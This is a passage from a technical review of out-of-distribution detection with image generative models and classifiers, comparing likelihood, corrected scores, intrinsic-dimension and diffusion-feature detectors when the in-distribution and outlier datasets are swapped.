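Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned. The swap changes the model's weights and therefore the values of $\alpha_c$, but their squares still can't be negative. The three variance differences change sign, so the formula now predicts a lower likelihood for CIFAR-10. This is essentially the Gaussian example from the previous section with different variances for the three colours. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

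The formula also predicts that reducing the variance of a set of images raises their likelihood. Moving the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards mid-grey raised their likelihood, as predicted. The formula correctly predicts the order of likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet too. That model assigns slightly higher likelihoods to the two CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet test images, and much higher likelihoods to SVHN.

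The weakest assumption is that pixels vary independently. Suppose images have two pixels, which have variance 1 and correlation 0.99 in A, but variance 0.5 and no correlation in B. Because B has half the variance at each pixel, the simplified formula predicts that it will outscore A under a model of A. But A's two pixels are almost always nearly equal and B's often aren't, so an exact Gaussian model of A gives B an average log-likelihood 24.1 lower than A's. An exact Gaussian model of B gives A an average 1.0 lower than B's, so each model scores its own dataset higher on average.

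Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, illustrate the same objection with a ball in the hole of a doughnut. The ball has the same mean as the doughnut and a smaller variance in every dimension, yet the two don't touch. They also fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,300 on SVHN, and it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 100%.

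A Gaussian is the simplest constant-volume flow, and its log-density is quadratic, so the Taylor expansion is exact. The formula still predicts the wrong sign here, because of its assumptions about the means and correlations, yet it predicts the right sign for Glow, where the expansion is much less accurate. It is therefore hard to accept the formula as the explanation for Glow, even though its predictions fit. The derivation also treats the shifts inside the flow as constants, whereas a neural network computes them from other pixels in the same image.

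### Thin regions with little probability

A CIFAR-10 model never generates house numbers, although it gives SVHN images high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data can vary around a given point. For example, the points on a sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of two, even though the sheet lies in a three-dimensional room.

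They illustrate it with a fitted model in three dimensions that has two Gaussian parts far apart, one for the ID data and one for the outliers:

$$p(x) = (1-\delta)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_{\text{in}},\Sigma_{\text{in}}) + \delta\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_{\text{out}},\Sigma_{\text{out}})$$

The ID part has standard deviations $\sigma$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so it looks like a thin sheet. The outlier part has $\varepsilon$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, so it looks like a thread. Take $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The peak density of each part is its share of the probability divided by the product of its standard deviations and by $(2\pi)^{3/2}$, which is about 15.75:

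| Part | Share of probability | Product of standard deviations | Peak density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID (sheet) | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 634 |
| Outliers (thread) | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 6,349 |

The thread has ten times the density of the sheet but a ten-thousandth of the volume, so it holds only about a thousandth of the probability. If the ID test points come from the sheet and the outliers from the thread, likelihood has an AUROC of about 8%, which is in the range of the real results above. Yet only about one in a thousand samples from the model would be an outlier.

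In general, the outliers have the higher peak when their share $\delta$ exceeds roughly $(\varepsilon/\sigma)^k$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions they lack. Here $k$ is 1. If they lacked ten dimensions, a share of $10^{-40}$ would be enough, and nobody would ever see an outlier among the generated images.

When the datasets are swapped, the thread is the ID data and the sheet is the outliers. The sheet has 10,000 times the volume of the thread, so it can reach a higher density than the thread only if it has more than 99.99% of the probability. Training prevents this, so the failure can only occur when the outliers have fewer dimensions than the ID data.

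Kamkari and colleagues checked this by estimating the dimension from the models themselves. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gives MNIST images higher likelihoods than clothing images, and the estimated dimension is lower around the MNIST images, as predicted. For diffusion models, the estimator they use gives very different values from established methods, so only the order of the estimates is useful.

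This account shows that a spike over the outliers is possible and would go unnoticed. It doesn't explain why a model trained on clothes would have one exactly where the handwritten digits are. Kamkari and colleagues admit that this could look like an unbelievable coincidence, and they cite work on what flows learn from neighbouring pixels.

### What flows learn from neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside RealNVP and Glow, which both consist of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the image into two parts. It leaves the first part, $x_{\text{id}}$, as it is, and a neural network uses it to calculate a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the second part:

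$$y = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\cdot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

The volume term is the sum of the values of $s$, so training favors large scales. But a large scale also magnifies $x_{\text{change}} + t$, which makes the latent code less likely. The layer can produce both a large scale and a likely code only if $-t$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$. An image therefore has a high likelihood when the layers can predict one half of its pixels from the other half.

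Many of the layers split the image like a chessboard, so each missing pixel has known pixels on all sides. The model can predict it most easily by copying its neighbours, which works for almost any image. A RealNVP model trained on Fashion-MNIST accurately fills in the missing pixels of MNIST digits, although it was not trained on digits. The predicted scales are largest in flat areas of one colour. MNIST and SVHN have more of these areas than Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which explains why they get higher likelihoods even from models trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, respectively.

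Splitting the image into top and bottom halves instead shows a second mechanism. When the layers predicted the bottom half from the top and then the top from the bottom, the first layer did badly but later ones predicted almost perfectly, even on digits. A network trained on clothes could not predict the top half of a digit from the bottom half alone, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decodes it.

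If this explanation is right, restricting the layers should help. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted a bottleneck into the networks that calculate $s$ and $t$, forcing all the information through a few numbers. With 50 or 10 numbers, the Fashion-MNIST model gave clothes much higher likelihoods than digits. The likelihood of the digits fell as the bottleneck narrowed, while that of the clothes stayed the same. The bottleneck helped less on CelebA→SVHN, where SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

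They also trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. These features should reflect what an image shows more than how smooth it is.

| RealNVP trained on | CIFAR-10→SVHN | SVHN→CIFAR-10 | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 6.0% | 98.4% | −92.4 |
| EfficientNet features | 73.3% | 99.98% | −26.7 |

The inversion disappears, and the gap shrinks by more than two thirds. Having fewer dimensions can't fully explain this, because 1,792 features remain. But copying neighbouring pixels can't fully explain the original gap either, because a sizeable gap remains in the same direction. On two tables of particle physics measurements, which have no neighbouring pixels to copy, RealNVP's AUROCs ranged from 70.7% to 87.6% over both directions, with gaps of 13 and 15 points.

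According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) similarly found that low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional models. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers and suggest that other flows behave similarly. The PixelCNN, the VAE and the diffusion model have no coupling layers but show the same inversion. The idea extends naturally to a PixelCNN, which predicts pixels from nearby ones by design, but applying it to the VAE and the diffusion model is more of a guess.

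### Are the data or the models to blame?

According to the variance and entropy accounts, the failure comes from the data, and even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would fail on SVHN. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the related idea that a model's density may not be highest in its typical set, the region where nearly all of its samples fall. The ten-dimensional Gaussian in the previous section is an example.

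Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation of the image results. If SVHN images have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the two distributions overlap, so no detector can be perfect, even with exact knowledge of CIFAR-10. A badly fitted model can also separate the two datasets better than the perfect one. They show this with a wrong model whose density is proportional to $p_A(x)/p_B(x)$, which ranks inputs exactly as the best possible score does. They find these consequences implausible for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and conclude that the high likelihoods are errors in the fitted models.

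The Gaussian pair has both consequences, so they aren't a problem for the opposing view. The argument depends on whether real image datasets overlap. Just and Ghosal found that a plane in pixel space completely separates Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a network with only three hidden units, using 30 numbers per image, correctly labelled 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of the SVHN images.

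This makes a large overlap very unlikely, but the typical-set account doesn't depend on one. According to that account, images like those in SVHN have a high density but a tiny probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution, so 60,000 CIFAR-10 images wouldn't be expected to contain any.

 blame neither the data alone nor the fit, since a perfect model's ranking can change with the coordinates. However, their argument also needs an overlap, because a density of zero stays zero under any invertible change of coordinates.

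Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues about the overlap, finding it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common. But they reject poor fit as the explanation because the inversion persisted when they replaced the ID test images with images the model had generated. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. A model fits the distribution of its own samples perfectly by definition, so a mismatch between the model and the ID images can't be necessary for the inversion.

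This is good evidence that the learned density has the shape of the sheet and the thread. Generated images can't test Zhang and colleagues' claim, though, which is that the model puts density in places where the real data have none. Kamkari and colleagues also believe the true density is close to zero at the outliers, which means the model is wrong there. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call a model poorly fitted when its error involves almost no probability.

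Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the training objective doesn't determine how much density a model assigns to outliers. Given any model with a bounded density, there is another with the same density at all the training images, and so the same training likelihood, but an arbitrarily high density at any finite set of outliers. Which one training finds depends on the architecture and the optimiser. They also trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and it clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN in both directions. RealNVP can therefore separate the two datasets, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so.

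### The same data with different models

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when only the model changes. If the ranking is a property of the data, all well-fitted models should produce roughly the same one.

Models of image probability disagree on Fashion-MNIST→Omniglot, where the outliers are handwritten characters from many alphabets. Kamkari and colleagues report an AUROC of 8.5% for their flow and 95.2% for their diffusion model, both using plain likelihood. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports 100% for a VAE on the same pair, although its images may have been prepared differently. The same VAE gets 16.5% when the outliers are MNIST digits and 63.0% when they are handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST. All three outlier sets consist of simple strokes on a plain background, so simplicity alone doesn't determine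 the result.

Just and Ghosal argue that the inversion mainly affects models with convolutions and coupling layers. They tested two flows without either: masked autoregressive flows (MAF), which predict each value from the earlier ones, and a more flexible relative, the block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF). On CIFAR-10→SVHN, both of their MAF models had an AUROC of 100%, compared with 5.5% for Glow. Their results on Fashion-MNIST→MNIST are more mixed:

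| Model | Mean log-likelihood, Fashion-MNIST | Mean log-likelihood, MNIST | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 294 | −31 | 86.5% |
| MAF, 5 layers | 613 | −517 | 91.8% |
| MAF, 10 layers | 1,749 | 1,267 | 73.5% |
| BNAF | 1,906 | 1,943 | 50% |

The AUROC comes from a logistic regression on the likelihoods. The regression can use whichever sign separates the datasets better, so the AUROC could hide an inversion. The average likelihoods show no inversion for the first three models, but BNAF gives the digits a slightly higher average than the clothes.

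The two models with the highest likelihoods on Fashion-MNIST are the worst detectors. The same may be true of CIFAR-10, where the Gaussian has a higher test likelihood than either MAF. If Just and Ghosal fitted the Gaussian on the pixel scale in their histograms, its test log-likelihood of 5,060 corresponds to about 4.6 bits per dimension, far worse than Glow's 3.46. Models that avoid the inversion may therefore do so partly because they describe the images less well. Better likelihoods don't prevent the inversion, which counts against the simplest version of the poor-fit account, but not against the version in which a tiny error is enough to cause it.

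Just and Ghosal also rotated the data before training, replacing the pixel values with coordinates along the main directions of variation. A rotation doesn't change the true densities, the entropy or the intrinsic dimension, so perfect models would give the same AUROC before and after. Instead, BNAF improved from 50% to 83% and the larger MAF from 73.5% to 86.2%, while the smaller MAF fell from 91.8% to 84.3%. These changes can only come from how the models fit the data. Any account that relies on the data alone, including one based on the choice of coordinates, therefore has trouble explaining them.

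The data still seem to determine which direction is at risk. In every clear inversion in the results above, the outliers come from the simpler dataset, and no model ranks CIFAR-10 above SVHN after training on SVHN. The choice of model affects whether the inversion occurs and how severe it is. Just and Ghosal tested only the direction in which Glow fails, so their results don't show how large the directional gap is for a Gaussian or a MAF.

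## Do corrected likelihood scores and diffusion detectors work in both directions?

Several corrections to likelihood improve detection in the direction where plain likelihood fails but worsen it in the direction where plain likelihood works. Kamkari and colleagues tested two well-known corrections with MNIST and SVHN as the in-distribution datasets, and the corrections did worse than plain likelihood in seven of eight comparisons. Papers often omit these tests because plain likelihood does well on them.

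### Subtracting a background

Ren and colleagues (2019) proposed a likelihood ratio:

$$s_A(x) = \log \hat p_A(x) - \log \hat q_A(x)$$

The background model $\hat q_A$ is trained on copies of A's images with some pixels randomly altered. The alterations damage an image's content more than its general statistics, such as how much of it is flat colour. Both models should give smooth images a high likelihood, so the subtraction should remove the advantage that smooth outliers have.

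Serrà and colleagues (2020) instead correct for complexity, using the size $L(x)$ of the compressed image file in bits:

$$s_A(x) = \log_2 \hat p_A(x) + L(x)$$

A simple image compresses to a small file, so it gets a smaller bonus. The resulting score is also a likelihood ratio, because a code of $L(x)$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. The compressor acts as a background model that needs no training and stays the same when the datasets are swapped.

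That has a cost. Suppose the models are perfect and both directions use the same background $q$. The average ID score is then $\text{KL}(A\|q)$, the average outlier score is $\text{KL}(B\|q) - \text{KL}(B\|A)$, and the mean gap is

$$D_q(A \to B) = \text{KL}(A\|q) - \text{KL}(B\|q) + \text{KL}(B\|A)$$

The first two terms are now the difference in how far each dataset lies from the background, instead of the difference in entropy as with plain likelihood. This difference also changes sign after the swap, so the two mean gaps still add up to $\text{KL}(A\|B) + \text{KL}(B\|A)$. A shared background therefore raises the mean gap in one direction by as much as it lowers it in the other. The correction can still be worthwhile, because changes in AUROC don't have to cancel out between the two directions.

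Ren and colleagues' background changes with the ID dataset, which can be worse. The sum of the mean gaps then gains two terms:

$$\big[\text{KL}(A\|q_A) - \text{KL}(A\|q_B)\big] + \big[\text{KL}(B\|q_B) - \text{KL}(B\|q_A)\big]$$

Both are negative if each background model resembles its own dataset more than it resembles the other, which is likely when it is trained on altered copies of its own dataset. The ratio can therefore fail in both directions, even with perfect models.

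Kim and Yoon re-implemented these corrections and several others on two flows and ran them in both directions. Their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in per cent, are:

| Score | ResFlow, CIFAR-10→SVHN | ResFlow, SVHN→CIFAR-10 | Glow, CIFAR-10→SVHN | Glow, SVHN→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6 | 99.7 | 8.1 | 99.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 96.4 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| Complexity correction | 79.4 | 99.1 | 87.2 | 52.7 |
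| Two-sided test on the likelihood | 88.7 | 99.4 | 49.3 | 98.9 |
| Two-sided test on the latent code | 93.4 | 99.0 | 65.4 | 97.8 |
| Gaussian mixture | 89.2 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 97.6 |

With ResFlow, the likelihood ratio lowers performance by about 3 points in the direction that worked. With Glow, the drop is 88 points, which moves the inversion to the other direction. On MNIST→Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio does much better with Glow (98.8%) than with ResFlow (8.7%). Kamkari and colleagues' version fails in both directions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with AUROCs of 29.9% and 30.2%.

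The complexity correction shows a clearer trade-off across papers. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, quote earlier diffusion results under the label "IC", presumably for input complexity. Adding these gives four versions:

| Model | CIFAR-10→SVHN | SVHN→CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow | 79.4% | 99.1% | Kim and Yoon |
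| Flow | 83.5% | 77.1% | Kamkari and colleagues |
| Glow | 87.2% | 52.7% | Kim and Yoon |
| Diffusion | 92.1% | 8.0% | Quoted by Rouzoumka and colleagues |

Across the four versions, the better the correction works with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the worse it works with SVHN as the ID dataset. In the diffusion row the two AUROCs sum to 100.1%, and for the other two reversible pairs in the same results they sum to 100.1% and 100.0%. The detector therefore seems to rank the images in almost the same order after the swap. This would happen if the file size outweighed the likelihood, because the detector would then treat complex images as ID whatever the ID dataset was. The evidence is only suggestive, since the four versions use different models and training, but a table with just the CIFAR-10→SVHN column would rank them in the opposite order to the reverse test.

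### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) proposed a typicality test, which flags an input if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. For single images, the score is

$$s_A(x) = -\big|\log \hat p_A(x) - m_A\big|$$

where $m_A$ is the average log-likelihood of images from A. This drops the assumption that a higher likelihood always means a better match.

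The two Gaussians from earlier, with standard deviation 1 for A and $\sigma$ for B in each of $d$ dimensions, show why it helps. The average squared distance of A's samples from the centre is $d$, so the two scores are

$$s_A(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big|\,\|x\|^2 - d\,\big|, \qquad s_B(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\frac{\|x\|^2}{\sigma^2} - d\right|$$

| Example | Score | A→B | B→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | Likelihood | 6.3% | 93.7% |
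| $d=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | Two-sided | 77.8% | 92.5% |
| $d=10$, $\sigma=0.5$ | Likelihood | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| $d=10$, $\sigma=0.5$ | Two-sided | 91.3% | 96.9% |

In one dimension, the outliers lie close to zero, so their $x^2$ is almost 1 below A's average. A sample $a$ now outranks an outlier $b$ if $a^2$ lies between $b^2$ and $2 - b^2$, as it does for most samples from A. The reverse direction loses about one point because the test also penalises samples from B that lie very close to the centre.

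The repair depends on the outliers having unusual likelihoods. Suppose we keep $d=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$ but move the mean of B to 0.995. B's average squared distance from zero is then $0.995^2 + 0.1^2 \approx 1$, the same as A's, so both datasets have the same average log-likelihood under A.

| Score | A→B | B→A |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 67.8% | 96.1% |
| Two-sided | 7.8% | 95.4% |

Nearly all the outliers have a likelihood close to A's average, while the likelihoods of A's samples vary more. The two-sided test therefore rates the outliers as more typical of A than A's own samples. This makes a mediocre detector badly inverted, even though the two datasets are easy to tell apart by their position.

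Something similar may happen with CIFAR-10 and CelebA. In Kim and Yoon's results for ResFlow, the two-sided test lowers the score for CIFAR-10→CelebA from 63.5% to 36.3% and raises the score for CelebA→CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 60.8%. Both plain likelihood scores are close to chance, so the likelihoods of the two datasets must overlap heavily.

Another version of the test uses the flow's latent code $z$, which should lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. Its score is $-\big|\sqrt{d} - \|z\|\big|$. It does well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ResFlow, but on MNIST→Fashion-MNIST it gets 0.6%, compared with 97.9% for plain likelihood.

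Osada and colleagues (2024) combine the two ideas. They fit a mixture of three Gaussians to the log-density of each ID image's latent code and the image's compressed size, then flag images with unusual combinations of the two. Theirs is the only older correction in the first table that exceeds 85% in both directions with both flows, but it still gets only 40.5% on CIFAR-10→CelebA with ResFlow.

### Adding the intrinsic dimension

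Kamkari and colleagues' own detector accepts an image only if it passes two tests:

$$\log \hat p_A(x) \ge \psi_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{LID}_A(x) \ge \psi_2$$

LID is the local intrinsic dimension from the previous section. For a flow, it is estimated by counting the independent directions in which a small change to the latent code noticeably changes the image. The second test should catch outliers in thin regions of high density.

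The estimate needs a cut-off for what counts as a noticeable change. Kamkari and colleagues choose it so that the average estimate on ID training images matches the one from a standard method that compares neighbouring images. This calibration uses no outliers. It raises the result in the failing direction, CIFAR-10→SVHN, from 73.0% with a fixed, tiny cut-off to 93.6%, and leaves SVHN→CIFAR-10 unchanged at 98.7%.

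| A→B | Likelihood, A→B | Likelihood, B→A | With LID, A→B | With LID, B→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 6.3% | 98.7% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 7.3% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| CelebA→SVHN | 14.6% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 39.1% | 92.1% | 65.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 49.0% | 56.2% | 49.1% |

These results are for their flow. Their diffusion model does about as well, with 94.4% on CIFAR-10→SVHN and an unchanged 99.6% in reverse.

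The second test never lowers the AUROC because of how Kamkari and colleagues calculate it. With two thresholds, the possible results are scattered points instead of a single curve. For each share of accepted outliers, they take the highest share of ID images that any pair of thresholds accepts, and they report the area under the resulting curve. Setting $\psi_2$ to zero switches the second test off, so this curve can't fall below the one for likelihood alone.

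This measure also favors inverted detectors. If the second test used a random number instead of the dimension, it would accept equal shares of both datasets, and the area would rise from 6.3% to about 50%. The dimension does much better than that on the first three dataset pairs. But finding the best pairs of thresholds requires the outliers, and in practice an operator would have to choose one pair in advance. The 93.6% is therefore a best case and not strictly comparable with the AUROC of a single score.

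### SPEM

Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds noise to each test image before calculating its likelihood:

$$s_A(x) = \log \hat p_A(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \alpha^2(1-\lambda_A(x))^2 I\big)$$

The similarity $\lambda_A(x)$ measures how closely the image's features match those of the most similar training image in A. The features come from ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet. An image that resembles nothing in A gets more noise, which raises its entropy and lowers its likelihood. Kim and Yoon use the same noise setting, $\alpha = 0.4$, for all ten tests with ResFlow.

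Each cell below gives the AUROC of A→B followed by that of B→A, in per cent:

| A→B | Likelihood | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 2.6 / 99.7 | 99.2 / 100.0 | 99.5 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 2.8 / 99.5 | 93.6 / 99.9 | 95.3 / 99.9 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 1.6 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 63.5 / 58.2 | 98.3 / 100.0 | 98.9 / 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | 88.0 / 97.9 | 92.1 / 100.0 | 94.5 / 100.0 |

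SPEM improves on likelihood in all ten tests, but using $\lambda_A(x)$ alone as the score, without a flow, matches or beats SPEM in nine of them. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim that SPEM beats similarity.

A variant of SPEM gives the flow only the noise $\varepsilon$, without the image, so the flow can respond only to the amount of noise, which the similarity determines. This variant still scores 99.4% on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 100.0% in reverse. SPEM is therefore good evidence that ImageNet features work in both directions on these pairs, but weak evidence that a flow's likelihood does.

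To check whether the flow can add anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the similarities with random numbers that separate the datasets only moderately. On SVHN→CIFAR-10, SPEM then got 81.6%, and the random similarities alone got 75.9%. They report this experiment only with SVHN as the ID dataset, where plain likelihood already gets above 99%. The result doesn't show whether the flow would help or hurt if CIFAR-10 were the ID dataset.

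### Swapping the reference data under a frozen diffusion model

In the tests so far, swapping the datasets also meant replacing the generative model. Rouzoumka and colleagues instead use the same frozen, pretrained diffusion model (the backbone) to extract features in both directions. The ID dataset supplies only the detector's reference images. They call this relative OOD because an outlier is an image that differs from the reference images, whether or not the backbone was trained on images like it.

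CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as the ID dataset against four outlier sets: the other two, CIFAR-100, and the texture dataset DTD. This makes 12 directed tests per backbone. Six of these form three pairs with the datasets swapped, while CIFAR-100 and DTD serve only as outlier sets.

Their detector, Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), adds a little noise to an image and runs it through the backbone once. The main version records the activity in two blocks of the network, one early and one late, and summarises each channel by its mean and standard deviation over the image. Write $z_{kj}(x)$ for the $j$-th of the $n_k$ resulting numbers from block $k$. The score is

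$$s_A(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\frac{(z_{kj}(x)-\mu_{kj})^2}{v_{kj}}$$

where $\mu_{kj}$ and $v_{kj}$ are the mean and variance of that number over A's training images. It resembles a Mahalanobis score with a single class and no correlations. The swap changes only $\mu$ and $v$, while the features $z$ stay the same.

The results below use EDM, one of the two families of diffusion model in the study:

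| A→B | Backbone trained on | A→B | B→A | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 99.6% | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | CelebA | 87.9% | 95.5% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 98.8% | −52.0 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | CelebA | 95.7% | 96.3% | −0.6 |
| CelebA→SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | +0.9 |
| CelebA→SVHN | CelebA | 98.9% | 99.3% | −0.4 |

For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, changing the backbone's training data while keeping the test images and scoring formula the same removes almost the entire gap. The effect is weaker in the other model family, where the gap shrinks from −45.7 to −9.0 points. A directional gap therefore can't depend on the two datasets alone.

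Surprisingly, the failure occurs when the backbone was trained on the ID dataset. CIFAR-10 is varied, so its features in that backbone probably spread widely enough to include those of most faces. Faces vary much less, so CIFAR-10 images fall outside their range after the swap. This would be the same effect as in the example of the wide and narrow Gaussians, but in feature space instead of pixel space.

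The CelebA backbone has an unusual advantage on CIFAR-10→CelebA because it was trained on the outlier dataset. Training on the outliers doesn't seem necessary for a high score, though. In a separate comparison, Rouzoumka and colleagues report 99.4% on CIFAR-10→CelebA and 99.9% in reverse for a backbone trained on ImageNet. That comparison can't isolate the effect of having seen the outliers, because they matched its conditions less carefully and ImageNet is much larger and more varied than CelebA. The CelebA backbone isn't better in general either, since it does 9 points worse on CIFAR-10→SVHN.

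Other detectors behave differently with the same frozen backbones. Rouzoumka and colleagues tested a version of DDPM-OOD, which adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures the error pixel by pixel. With the CIFAR-10 backbone, it gets 12.4% on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 90.7% in reverse, and 3.5% on CelebA→SVHN and 96.5% in reverse. Each pair sums to about 100% (103.1% and 100.0%), so the ranking of the images hardly changes when the datasets are swapped. This makes sense because the swap only changes the constants that normalise the errors, and simple images are easy to reconstruct whatever the reference data. Kamkari and colleagues got 87.6% and 98.4% in the two directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a related detector, but they trained a new diffusion model on each ID dataset and used a pretrained image network to help measure the error.

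Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the gradient of the log-density, which measures how steeply the density changes around an image. They compute its length at ten noise levels and learn which combinations of lengths are normal for ID images. This works like a two-sided test with ten numbers instead of one. In their introductory example, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST couldn't separate MNIST from Fashion-MNIST at the lowest noise level, but it could when they used all ten levels. They show this example only with Fashion-MNIST as the training set.

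Rouzoumka and colleagues quote earlier results of 95.7% and 97.6% for this method on CIFAR-10→SVHN and its reverse, with models trained for each ID dataset. With their frozen CIFAR-10 backbone from the EDM family, the scores are 66.3% and 93.7%. Both CIFAR-10→SVHN results use a backbone trained on CIFAR-10, so the choice of training dataset can't explain the drop, and differences in the network or the implementation must matter too. On CIFAR-10→CelebA, switching to the CelebA backbone lowers the method's AUROC from 49.0% to 27.8% with EDM, but raises it from 43.8% to 85.9% with the other model family. The backbone's training data can therefore decide whether a direction works, but its effect depends on the model family.

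## How much does the direction matter for detectors built on classifiers?

Classifier-based detectors usually have much smaller directional gaps than likelihood models. When Tajwar and colleagues trained classifiers on full datasets, swapping CIFAR-10 and SVHN changed the AUROC of MSP by only half a point, while other pairs had gaps of up to 14 points. With a tenth of the training data, the largest gap was 36 points.

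### How MSP and the Mahalanobis score work

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1, and MSP is the largest of them:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{\ell_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j(x)}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, MSP is 93.6%. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves MSP unchanged, because it depends only on how far the top logit is above the others. An outlier can therefore get a high score by fitting one class much better than the rest, even if it fits none of them well.

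The Mahalanobis score instead uses the distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ in its formula gives more weight to directions in which ID images of the same class vary little. For example, suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving one unit from the class mean then adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second.

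Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets to show how confidence and distance can give different results. In the first, the two ID classes are centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers on (6.5, 6.5). The outliers lie farther from a linear classifier's boundary between the two classes than any ID example does, so the classifier is most confident about them, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. Using the distance to the nearest training example as the score gives an AUROC of 100%.

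In the second dataset, the outliers lie between the two ID classes, close to the boundary and to a few stray ID examples. MSP now gets 100%, and the distance to the nearest training example gets 32.5%.

### Three pairs in both directions

For their main experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tested each classifier on up to six outlier sets, which made 16 directed tests. Six of these form three reversible pairs. They didn't use outliers to tune either score, and they took the Mahalanobis features from the end of the network only. The results are averages of three runs:

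| A→B | Score | A→B | B→A | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | MSP | 86.7% | 78.1% | +8.6 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 89.7% | 75.3% | +14.4 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | MSP | 95.0% | 95.5% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 96.3% | −1.2 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | MSP | 80.7% | 95.0% | −14.3 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 96.0% | −7.9 |

Unlike Glow, these classifiers rank images very differently after the swap. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two MSP scores sum to 190.5%. The share of pairs in which the SVHN image outranks the CIFAR-10 image therefore rises by 90.5 points when the classifier trains on SVHN instead of CIFAR-10, compared with 4.6 points for Glow.

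Both pairs with a sizeable gap include CIFAR-100, and the score is always lower when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. Results on the other outlier sets suggest that this depends more on the CIFAR-100 classifier than on the particular pair. With MSP, that classifier scores between 78.1% and 82.7% on all five of its outlier sets, while the SVHN classifier scores between 94.8% and 96.5% on all six of its own. We could therefore have predicted a gap of roughly 15 points between CIFAR-100 and SVHN without testing the pair in either direction.

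The choice of outliers matters much more for CIFAR-10. Its classifier scores 95.0% when the outliers come from SVHN but only 74.3% when they are the celebrity faces in CelebA.

### The CIFAR pair with 23 detectors

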